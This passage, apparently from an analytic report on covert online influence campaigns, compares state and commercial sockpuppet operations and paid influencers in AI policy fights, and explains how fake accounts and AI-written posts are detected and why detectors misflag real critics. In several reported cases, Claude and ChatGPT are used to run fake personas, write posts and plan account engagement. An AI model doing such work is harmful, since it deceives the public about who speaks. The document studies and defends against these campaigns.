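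OpenAI could match some of these claims to public evidence. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on false claims of Jie's death in 2023, and accounts on several platforms had used an unusual hashtag that, according to the user, the anti-Takaichi campaign had launched. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove other claims, which concerned offline events or records that only the platforms hold.

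This operation failed on all five questions. Its accounts and much of its support were fake, at least some of its content was false, it relied on intimidation rather than reasons, and it tried to stop critics from speaking. The campaign against the dissidents is plainly suppression, while the campaign against Takaichi resembles aggressive politics carried out under false names.

The anti-Takaichi campaign did badly as persuasion. The videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In another report, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

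View counts, and any scale based on how widely material spreads, can't measure the success of a campaign to silence people. A threat works if one person reads it and stops posting. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, and that X had restricted the account of one, Hui Bo, after thousands of complaints. OpenAI confirmed in November 2025 that the account was restricted, but not that the complaints were the reason.

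### Influence for hire and an invented institute

The Chinese operators worked for a state, but other operators sell the same service to any paying client. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that promoted political views for clients in several countries outside the United States. These were views that state-backed campaigns often promote, but Anthropic did not confirm state involvement or name the clients.

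The business ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. It had Claude create a consistent personality and political outlook for each one, write replies in the right language, and prepare instructions for image-generation tools. Claude also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post. It is often unclear how people will use an assistant's text, but the deception is evident when the task is to manage a hundred fake personalities.

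The accounts failed the questions about identity and support, although Anthropic found that they mostly promoted moderate political views. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but engagement includes likes, which may have no effect. No post went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred a long, quiet presence to a burst of attention.

Operators can also invent experts. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of users in Russia who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably, along with harsh reports on France, Germany and other critics of Russia's war in Ukraine.

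The operators used ChatGPT for posts advertising the institute's articles, replies to real writers on the newsletter platform Substack, and German-language posts criticising Ukraine and the EU. ChatGPT did not write the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The website credited one, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

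That article was sound research by real specialists. The institute deceived readers by surrounding its index with competent scholarship borrowed from others, which made the index look like scholarship too. It therefore failed on honest identification and real support. It also failed on fairness, because it put false names on other people's work. The institute's ranking seems to give readers a reason to believe it, but because the authority behind it is invented, that reason is much weaker than they suppose.

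Most of the posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category 3. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

In its February report, OpenAI described a pro-Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The operation's Facebook pages had little impact, but publication on the news sites raised it to category 4. Convincing editors that the scholar was real evidently helped the operation more than posting directly to the public.

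### Who paid for Nvidia's defenders?

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and American politicians have argued for years over which ones it may sell to China. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had sided with the company. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that itself campaigns on AI policy.

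The accounts posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Over a year, they posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They opposed limits on chip exports, played down smuggling, defended Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter export limits. One account posted the same accusation under a congresswoman's post three times in eight minutes.

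Strong evidence indicates that the accounts were fake and worked together. Six of them defended Huang in nearly the same words, and the network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war with no obvious connection to computer chips. That mix suggests a supplier ran the accounts for several clients. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

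Tracing the supplier does not identify the client. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. Nvidia stood to gain from the posts, but so did its shareholders, its suppliers and anyone else who wanted the sales to go ahead. The posts alone do not show whether Nvidia paid for them or what the client asked the supplier to do.

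Whoever paid for it, the network failed the questions about identity and support. It often failed the question about reasons too, with replies such as "Peabrains". McGuire can still speak, but anyone who publicly takes his position now knows that a crowd of strangers may insult them. The thousands of posts reflect the network's effort but don't show how many real people read them.

A second investigation that month dealt with real people. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to share articles about AI, mostly without disclosing the payment. Some of the articles defended Nvidia's sales to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

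The evidence comes from the links, which took readers to an article through an intermediate address that recorded which influencer and campaign had brought them. Dowdell connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that offered influencers a fee for results such as clicks or sign-ups, according to its archived terms. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also invited followers to join the firm as paid influencers. Urban Legend declined to comment.

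This is good evidence that the posts passed through a system built to pay people, but weaker evidence that any particular influencer was paid for a particular post. It does not identify the client behind the Nvidia campaigns. One post did disclose that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group. Three of the articles the firm promoted were cautious about AI, so it seems to work for clients who disagree with one another.

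News coverage soon became somewhat less cautious. The headlines *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) presented the payments as fact, though the articles' summaries added "reportedly" and "allegedly". Udinmwen's article put the influencers' combined following at 14 million. The real audience was probably much smaller, because some people follow several of the influencers and many followers never see a given post.

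These influencers posted as themselves, so they were not sockpuppets. If the payments took place, the campaign failed on honest identification because it hid the influencers' interest, much like the manager who praises his water company without mentioning his job. It also failed on real support, since readers took paid work for spontaneous opinion. Some readers may also have been misled by one of the promoted articles, which praised the chip sales without naming an author and ran on a website that sells advertising in the form of editorials. The first tracked link to the article appeared within two and a half hours of publication.

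### The AI industry's anonymous friends

Build American AI also features in several other disputes. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry, while Build American AI runs advertisements supporting federal AI rules in place of state ones.

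In the best-documented case, a marketing agency offered Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, a deal to promote Build American AI's message. She wrote about it for *WIRED* in May 2026. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which is critical of the industry, agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. A staff member at one agency, SM4, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, complained in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), that the resulting advertisements on TikTok and Instagram were undisclosed.

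The evidence about the client is much stronger here than in the Nvidia case, because the agency named the client when it made the offer. An argument about Chinese AI can be reasonable, but this campaign crossed the line because viewers could not tell that the person making the argument had been hired to make it.

In another case, someone calling himself Michael Chen emailed Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, in April 2026 to request comment for a story about a Tennessee bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no sign of a reporter of that name at his supposed publication, and concluded that AI had generated the site, which ran articles attacking the AI industry's critics. Leading the Future said that it had not known about the site, that an outside vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

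That reply admits a link through the vendor but denies that the client knew. The reply may well be true, but the same separation between client and vendor protected the broadband companies in the net-neutrality case.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. "John Doomer" posed as one of them. It claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, and one of its posts paired a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

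Most astroturfing invents supporters, but "John Doomer" was an invented opponent. A reader who took the account for a real critic would have gotten a false impression of critics and a reason to ignore the next one. The account failed on identity and fairness, and it also hurt real critics' chances of a fair hearing.

Reports differ in how directly they say who paid. Obsolete writes that the reporters "connected" the accounts to Build American AI. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* alleges funding in its headline, but its text also describes the accounts more cautiously as tied to people connected to the super PAC. It adds that almost nobody except Leading the Future's affiliates spread the content, which suggests a small independent audience. Even so, "John Doomer" would belong in category 6, the top of the Breakout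 Scale, if the rifle post counts as a call for violence, because that category covers dangerous content as well as wide reach.

It is also unclear how far responsibility extends beyond these groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says that he acted in a personal capacity and that the company has "not provided funding or any other support" to either group. Obsolete reports that Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI continued to deny this, and a contribution from the company has not been established.

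Build American AI's supporter list is a milder case. The group says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. Those people apparently did sign up, unlike the millions whose names appeared on net-neutrality comments without their consent. Advertising for supporters is normal, and the claim would be fair if the group also said how it found them. Without that disclosure, "grassroots" suggests a movement that formed by itself.

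Nearly everyone who supplied this evidence has a stake in the argument. Johnston wants AI regulation and has written critically about its opponents. He concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many groups warning about AI are also well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Anthropic was a target of the pro-Nvidia accounts, and it gave $20 million to Public First, a group set up to oppose Leading the Future, according to *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. These interests do not make the findings false, but they are a reason to give most weight to evidence anyone can check, such as tracking links, archived posts and replies from the accused.

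### The Pentagon's covert accounts

Democratic governments have also run such campaigns. In August 2022, the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed accounts that Twitter and Meta had just removed. The accounts had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Many posed as local people, some with computer-generated faces, and others as independent news outlets. Meta later said it had found links to people associated with the US military.

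The covert accounts failed on identity and support, and they gained little by it. Most of their posts received no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and only 19% of the accounts had over 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their connection to the US military.

In June 2024, Reuters exposed a more harmful campaign. Chinese officials had spread the false claim that Americans brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. The US military responded from 2020 until mid-2021 by using fake accounts to tell people in the Philippines to distrust Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X. A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign. A Pentagon spokesperson said the military used social media to counter hostile influence, and pointed to China's own disinformation.

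This was counter-messaging in that the United States was responding to a lie by China. But an honest response would have given evidence about where the virus came from. The accounts instead frightened Filipinos, who had done nothing to the United States, away from a vaccine when they had few alternatives. The campaign failed the questions about identity, support and fairness, and a true grievance against China does not excuse this. Nobody knows how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign.

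No AI assistant wrote these posts, which mostly predate ChatGPT. They matter here because a military client could now ask an assistant for the same work and sincerely describe it as defence against a hostile narrative. An AI developer that makes exceptions for governments has to decide whether that description is enough to justify allowing the work.

### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports describe only campaigns that somebody caught. Anthropic says it chose its 2025 cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. That is a sensible way to choose cases for a warning, but it can't show how common any kind of campaign is. A developer also sees only its own users. The Chinese user claimed that colleagues had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. If so, much of that work would never have appeared in any American company's records.

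The small audiences could therefore mean that covert campaigns usually fail, or that investigators mostly catch the clumsy ones while the campaigns that persuade people are still running. An increase in reported cases could likewise mean more deception or better detection.

Investigators also rely heavily on what operators wrote about themselves, and operators who are reporting to a superior or selling a service have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI handles this fairly well by looking for independent evidence of the activity they describe and saying when it finds none, but readers can rarely check the private conversations behind the rest of its findings.

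The largest gap in the published record is lawful work. Nobody writes a report on a press officer who asks Claude to summarise the week's complaints and draft an honest reply. Yet her requests may look much like those in the threat reports, where operators also asked for translations, summaries and short comments. An assistant that learned to recognise misuse only from campaigns that were caught would suspect her too.

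Suppose 10,000 clients ask an assistant for a batch of short comments, and 100 of them plan to post the comments under false names. A filter that catches 90% of the dishonest clients and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would stop 90 dishonest clients and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the clients it flagged would be honest. If half the clients were dishonest, that share would fall to about 5%. Threat reports can't show which case is closer to reality because they leave out the honest clients.

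Exposing a covert campaign can also give organisations an excuse to dismiss real critics. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on covert posts about American data centres, which many local residents oppose for their own reasons. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) argues that claims of foreign influence over this opposition go beyond the evidence, and that they have obvious appeal because dissent is easier to dismiss once people associate it with a foreign power.

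## Telling a hostile campaign from genuine criticism

Anyone who monitors criticism has to judge the claims and the accounts separately, because a fake account can post a true claim and a frightened parent can post a false one. The water company can check the poisoning claim against its own test results, but those results won't show which of the accounts repeating it belong to real people.

To find that out, the company has to look for signs that accounts are working together under false identities, but people who sincerely agree often show the same signs. If the company trusts the signs too much, it will mistake its own customers for a hostile campaign and ignore their complaint about the late results.

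### Signs that accounts are working together

Pamment advises British officials to study how an account behaves, since they usually cannot find out who owns it. Warning signs include a profile that does not match what the account posts, or several accounts publishing identical text at the same moment. Some accounts also try to make a discussion so unpleasant that real people leave it. But someone willing to discuss or correct a false statement probably did not mean to mislead anyone.

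Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A parent may open her first X account to complain about the water, so the account will be new and have no followers. Forty parents may paste in the same paragraph because a local campaigner asked them to, and angry people can be rude without being insincere. Pamment therefore tells officials to investigate when several signs accumulate, and not to draw conclusions from one. The Russian operation False Façade, for example, used at least 23 fake news websites, most of which appeared within a short period, and that is much harder to explain innocently than forty matching posts.

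Repeated text is a useful clue that a campaign is paid. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compares campaigns on several continents and finds very similar patterns in all of them. The paper attributes this to hired operators, who don't care about the cause as volunteers do and so put little effort into giving each account its own personality or varying its posts. Closer supervision would cost their employer money. The paper's method looks for groups that coordinate their messages instead of scoring each account for signs of automation, which become unreliable when a person runs the account part of the time.

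Even if an AI assistant rewords every post, the accounts in a campaign still have to push the same message, often at about the same time, and an investigator can look for that pattern. But the members of a real parents' group also post similar messages at about the same time on the evening after a public meeting.

### Looking for text that AI wrote

Defenders can also use monitoring software to look for AI-written posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tests this under realistic conditions, where the people behind a campaign train a model to imitate the style of social media and keep it private. Detection is then much harder because defenders cannot study the model.

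*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, November 2026) presents a method that looks for clusters of AI-written messages instead of judging each message alone. Grimme had GPT write messages for invented campaigns and mixed them into streams of real posts, so it was known which messages were artificial. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, was the best of the detectors that scored the messages. The method then combined the scores by user, period and topic. One post that looks slightly artificial means little, but thirty of them from a few users on the same new topic in one afternoon deserve a closer look.

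The method recovered clear patterns from the invented campaigns. When Grimme applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election, it indicated increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The election result is weaker evidence, because Grimme had not planted those messages and could not check the answers in the same way. It also does not show that the users were deceiving anyone. A voter who asks Claude to fix her grammar may produce text that a detector flags, and Pamment says that using AI is not in itself a sign of a threat. RoBERTa ranked first among several detectors, but that ranking does not show how many of the water company's customers it would wrongly flag.

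Detectors may also wrongly flag ordinary channels mostly on one side of an argument. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, checks for this, and other tests should too. It sets each detector to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then measures what share of ordinary channels on each political side the detector wrongly flags. If the detector mostly flags one side, it has learned to recognise that side's politics.

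The same simulation measures "narrative laundering", in which ordinary users restate a campaign's message in their own posts. In real life, a parent who did this would be a genuine critic, and the company would still owe her an answer, even if she first saw the claim on a fake account.

### Why most flagged accounts can be real people

Suppose 10,000 accounts criticise the water company, and 500 of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real people. It flags 450 fakes and misses 50, but it also flags 950 real critics, so only 32% of the accounts it flags are fake.

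The detector is right about nine real people out of ten, but there are 19 real people for every fake. How far the company can trust a flag depends heavily on that ratio:

| Share of the 10,000 accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real critics flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 79% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The detector is nine times as likely to flag a fake account as a real one (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that an account is fake by nine. When 5% of accounts are fake, odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, which is a 32% chance that a flagged account is fake. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real account in 190.

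A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examines the 1,400 flagged accounts. It flags 405 of the fakes and 95 of the real people, so 81% of the accounts that both detectors flag are fake. This is why it helps to wait for several signs. But the signs often share a cause. The members of a new parents' group may have new accounts, identical text and matching posting times because they all joined the same campaign on the same evening. Counting these as three independent signs would make the company far too confident.

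A company can estimate how many accounts are fake even if its detector is too weak to justify accusing any one of them. If the detector flags 10% of real accounts and 90% of fakes, 10,000 real accounts would produce 1,000 flags. Each fake that replaces a real account adds 0.8 flags on average, so a total of 1,400 flags implies 500 fakes. The estimate depends on an accurate error rate, because a detector that actually flags 14% of real accounts would produce 1,400 flags with no fakes at all.

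### The Hamilton 68 list

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that claimed to track Russian influence operations on Twitter. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched it in August 2017. It followed 600 accounts that analysts had identified as spreading Russian propaganda, according to a Reuters story carried by Fortune (2017).

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes a list of accounts drawn from three networks: openly pro-Russian users, users who took part in disinformation campaigns linked to Russian media, and automated accounts that promoted others. The researchers ranked accounts partly by how much they interacted with the rest of their network. They deliberately included people influenced by Russian media who might not realise they belonged to a pro-Russian network. A sincere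 American who often shared the same stories could therefore end up on the list.

The Alliance estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, which would leave no more than 12 mistakes. But this figure measured whether accounts were relevant to the networks, not whether Russians ran them. So the list could have been 98% accurate even if most of the people on it were ordinary Americans.

Twitter's staff used its own data to reconstruct the list and, according to *The Twitter Files*, found little evidence that most of the accounts were Russian or automated. In an internal email quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained that Hamilton 68 was wrongly labeling genuine conservative users as Russian bots. The public learned of this only in 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published a story that drew on Twitter's emails and interviews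 with people on the list, as he explains in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never called all the accounts Russian bots, and had repeatedly told journalists that some belonged to real users and many were not in Russia. It blamed journalists, pundits and politicians for leaving this out. The complaint is partly fair, since the original methodology contained clear warnings. But advertising the dashboard as a tracker of Russian influence operations encouraged the misreading, and its makers had not individually verified every account.

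The Alliance also kept the names secret because it did not want to accuse anyone wrongly. This protected people on the list from harassment, but it also meant they could not object and almost nobody outside Twitter could check the list. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018. Its replacement follows only accounts that openly belong to governments or state-backed media, which largely removes the risk of mistaking a citizen for an agent.

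### The dispute over data centres

AI companies need data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Many Americans do not want one nearby. OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), described two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had secretly joined arguments about American technology.

One group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips saying that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They based some strips on a real regional newspaper's reporting about a grid operator's auctions for future generating capacity. Fake accounts then posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories. The group also tried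 to harass Chinese dissidents, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on one of them, Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li.

The other group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and asked ChatGPT to draw President Trump but not Chinese leader Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted the post seemed fake, was created in late 2025, and had few or no followers.

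Some real newcomers would show those signs too, but OpenAI also had private evidence. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and, in one case, called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform on instruction. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the second group worked for. It also found an account that had shared images with an earlier Chinese operation, but said this was not enough to prove a connection. A water company studying public posts would have much less evidence.

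According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), the activity dated from late 2025 and early 2026, and most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

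OpenAI had an obvious stake in the argument, since it depends on data centres and its report describes them as a foundation of American technological leadership. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) pointed out that a sceptic would expect such a company to present opposition as Chinese influence. It also objected to OpenAI saying that the accounts "claimed" data centres raised prices, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% near them.

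The facts about prices are less clear than TechSpot suggests. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) concludes that data centres did not raise electricity bills through 2024 and in some places lowered them. Prices near a data centre can rise for other reasons, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. The fake Americans were therefore promoting a disputed claim that many real Americans believe. The campaign was deceptive because its operators hid who they were.

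OpenAI called the debate legitimate and reported that the posts had not spread. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, as telling journalists, "The debate existed already". These statements are a good defence against the charge that OpenAI dismissed real critics. They do not fully answer the complaint about emphasis, because OpenAI chose to publicise a campaign with almost no audience on a subject that matters greatly to its business. Readers could have judged the report more easily if it had acknowledged that interest.

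X published a similar finding in August 2026. It had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which (0.1%) had posted about data centres in ways it thought could manipulate a legitimate debate. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details of the operators, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) pointed out that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need data centres. It also called the organic opposition "very real", which makes its headline hard to justify.

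### When residents become suspects

Some investors in data centres went much further than OpenAI or X. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a giant one in Utah, said his team had found two Chinese "cells" in the state. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a local non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied it. According to Michigan Public, the non-profit's tax records showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, although O'Leary had reportedly claimed China was sending it millions of dollars. He did not respond to NPR's questions. Meanwhile, the non-profit was suing on behalf of five residents who said nobody had adequately consulted them.

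The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* makes a more serious case for foreign involvement. It relies on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes cryptocurrency, which alleges links between foreign donors and American campaigners. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups, and that they have helped to block data centres in one or two places. But those groups had many angry residents on their side. An organisation's funding is a good reason to ask it for disclosure, but not to doubt everyone who agrees with it.

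Researchers who looked for a large covert campaign found little. According to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, had followed the subject for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the online opposition to data centres. It noted two exceptions: a network with AI-generated profile pictures that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have posted about data centres simply to make money.

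Surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks than posts are, because pollsters choose whom to ask. In a representative survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March, while views of AI in general had barely moved (Rozansky, 2026, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). In a larger Pew Research Center survey, half of the 10,548 respondents thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). In late November, Rasmussen Reports still found a majority opposed to local construction (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

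These polls cannot show why people changed their minds. But 12 percentage points is about 30 million American adults, and posts that hardly anyone saw could not have persuaded that many people.

Opposition was also strong offline. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, reports that 90% of public comments on data centres at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who attend these meetings are usually more worried than their neighbours, so this figure overstates opposition in the whole population. But it is much harder to fake a speaker at a council meeting than an account on X.

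OpenAI later gave residents a more useful reply than any report about fake accounts. In November 2026 it repeated a promise to pay the full cost of powering its data centres, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI重申将承担数据中心供电成本* (2026). For data centres it owns and operates, it also promised to consult local communities, publish its plans and avoid secrecy agreements with officials. These promises address the residents' complaint regardless of who else has been repeating it, and residents can check whether OpenAI keeps them.

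### Deciding what deserves a response

The British government's RESIST guidance, whose current third edition Pamment developed, helps officials decide which claims to answer. According to the OECD, the government used the first version to train more than 500 officials and communications professionals in Britain and abroad. In *Disinformation*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Thomas-Symonds (2026) confirms that officials use a software service called Storyzy to find examples of false information.

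An official first examines the message and sets aside opinions that don't rest on a false claim. She then considers whether the message supports a wider misleading story and whether the accounts spreading it seem authentic. Next, she weighs the possible harm to public debate, public safety or national interests. If there may be an organised threat, she passes the case to specialists to investigate.

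The water company should therefore respond differently to different posts. "The company is greedy" is an opinion, so the company can leave it alone. The claim that the water is poisonous is false and could frighten parents into buying bottled water they cannot easily afford. The company should correct it promptly, even if every account repeating it is real. The complaint about the late results is true, so the company should explain and apologize rather than treat it as a threat.

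Pamment's approach is sensible because it gives officials several chances to stop before they treat a critic as an opponent. Its weak point is the harm criterion, because "public debate" is a broad enough category that an official could use it against almost any angry post. The water company could reduce this problem by having someone outside its press office review any claim the office wants to call hostile. That person should have the test records, since the press office may be the last to admit that a critic is right.

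### Counting claims without following critics

To do all this, the company needs to know what people are claiming and how often, but rarely who they are. By contrast, one of the Chinese users in OpenAI's June report wanted a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos, keep logs and send alerts. ChatGPT refused only in part. It did not suggest how to collect data for surveillance, but it gave general advice on storing and managing data, which a surveillance system also has to do.

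An assistant can do honest monitoring with much less personal data. The company could replace usernames with random codes before the analysis, which would still show whether fifty posts came from fifty accounts or one. The daily summary would then list each claim, the number of accounts making it, a few examples without names, and the evidence for and against it. The summary would still list "The results were late" as a true claim, even if many fake accounts had repeated it.

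The company should keep evidence about suspected fakes in a separate file, use it only to report them to the platform, and delete it when the matter is closed. The file should not include a parent merely because she shared a fake account's post. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent also supports limiting these records, but the error rates are a reason to do so even where no rule applies. In the example with 500 fakes, a press office that opened a file on every flagged account would keep records on 950 real critics.

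A press officer can still answer a customer who asks a question in public. She needs the customer's name to do that, but not the customer's other posts.

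## Experiments on whether open rebuttal works and what concealment adds

Experiments on human audiences show that relevant facts change minds even when people know that an AI model is trying to persuade them. This offers some reassurance to organisations that answer critics under their own name and may worry that less scrupulous rivals will persuade more people. But hiding the source makes messages more persuasive in some settings, and a few fake comments can mislead readers about what other people think.

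In most of these experiments, participants rate a statement, often from 0 to 100, then read a message or talk to an AI model, and then rate the statement again. The researchers assign people at random to different versions of the message, so differences between the groups are probably due to the message. The effects are averages, so a ten-point fall may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

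### Debunking by an AI that people know is an AI

The best-known results come from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

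In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not significantly rebounded ten days or two months later. In a second experiment, the effect was smaller, at 12.3 points. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. The model persuaded people without relying much on misleading claims. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims they evaluated as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

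In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they worked. Among 1,290 Americans, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds, by 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate, and by 13.8 when the AI kept its replies to about half the usual length. None of these three results differed reliably from that of the standard conversation. But when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

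This comes close to a practical trial of the publicity test, since the persuader announced its aim and still succeeded. Only 132 people received the announcement, so the estimate of its effect is imprecise, and announcing the aim might have reduced persuasion by as much as six points or increased it by two or three.

A press officer replying to a worried parent on social media rarely gets three rounds of conversation. In a second experiment with 903 people, the same paper also tested a single message tailored to what each person had written. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after a chat about something else. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. This suggests that the water company could get much of the benefit of a conversation by reading a parent's post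 carefully and answering it once, with the relevant test result.

### How long a warning lasts

*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* explains that the most common method of prebunking is modelled on vaccination. The communicator warns people that someone will try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened version of the misleading message and refutes it. For example, the water company could show a cropped laboratory report that gives a lead reading without units, and explain why the number means nothing without them.

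The protection fades, though reminders help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the benefits of educational games seemed to fade faster. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes effects that lasted at least a week, and three months or more when people received brief reminders.

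Prebunking also depends on anticipating particular tactics and often fails to carry over to other subjects, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). In the paper's experiment, talking to an AI reduced false beliefs but did not build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. An organisation that corrects one rumour should therefore expect to have to correct the next one as well.

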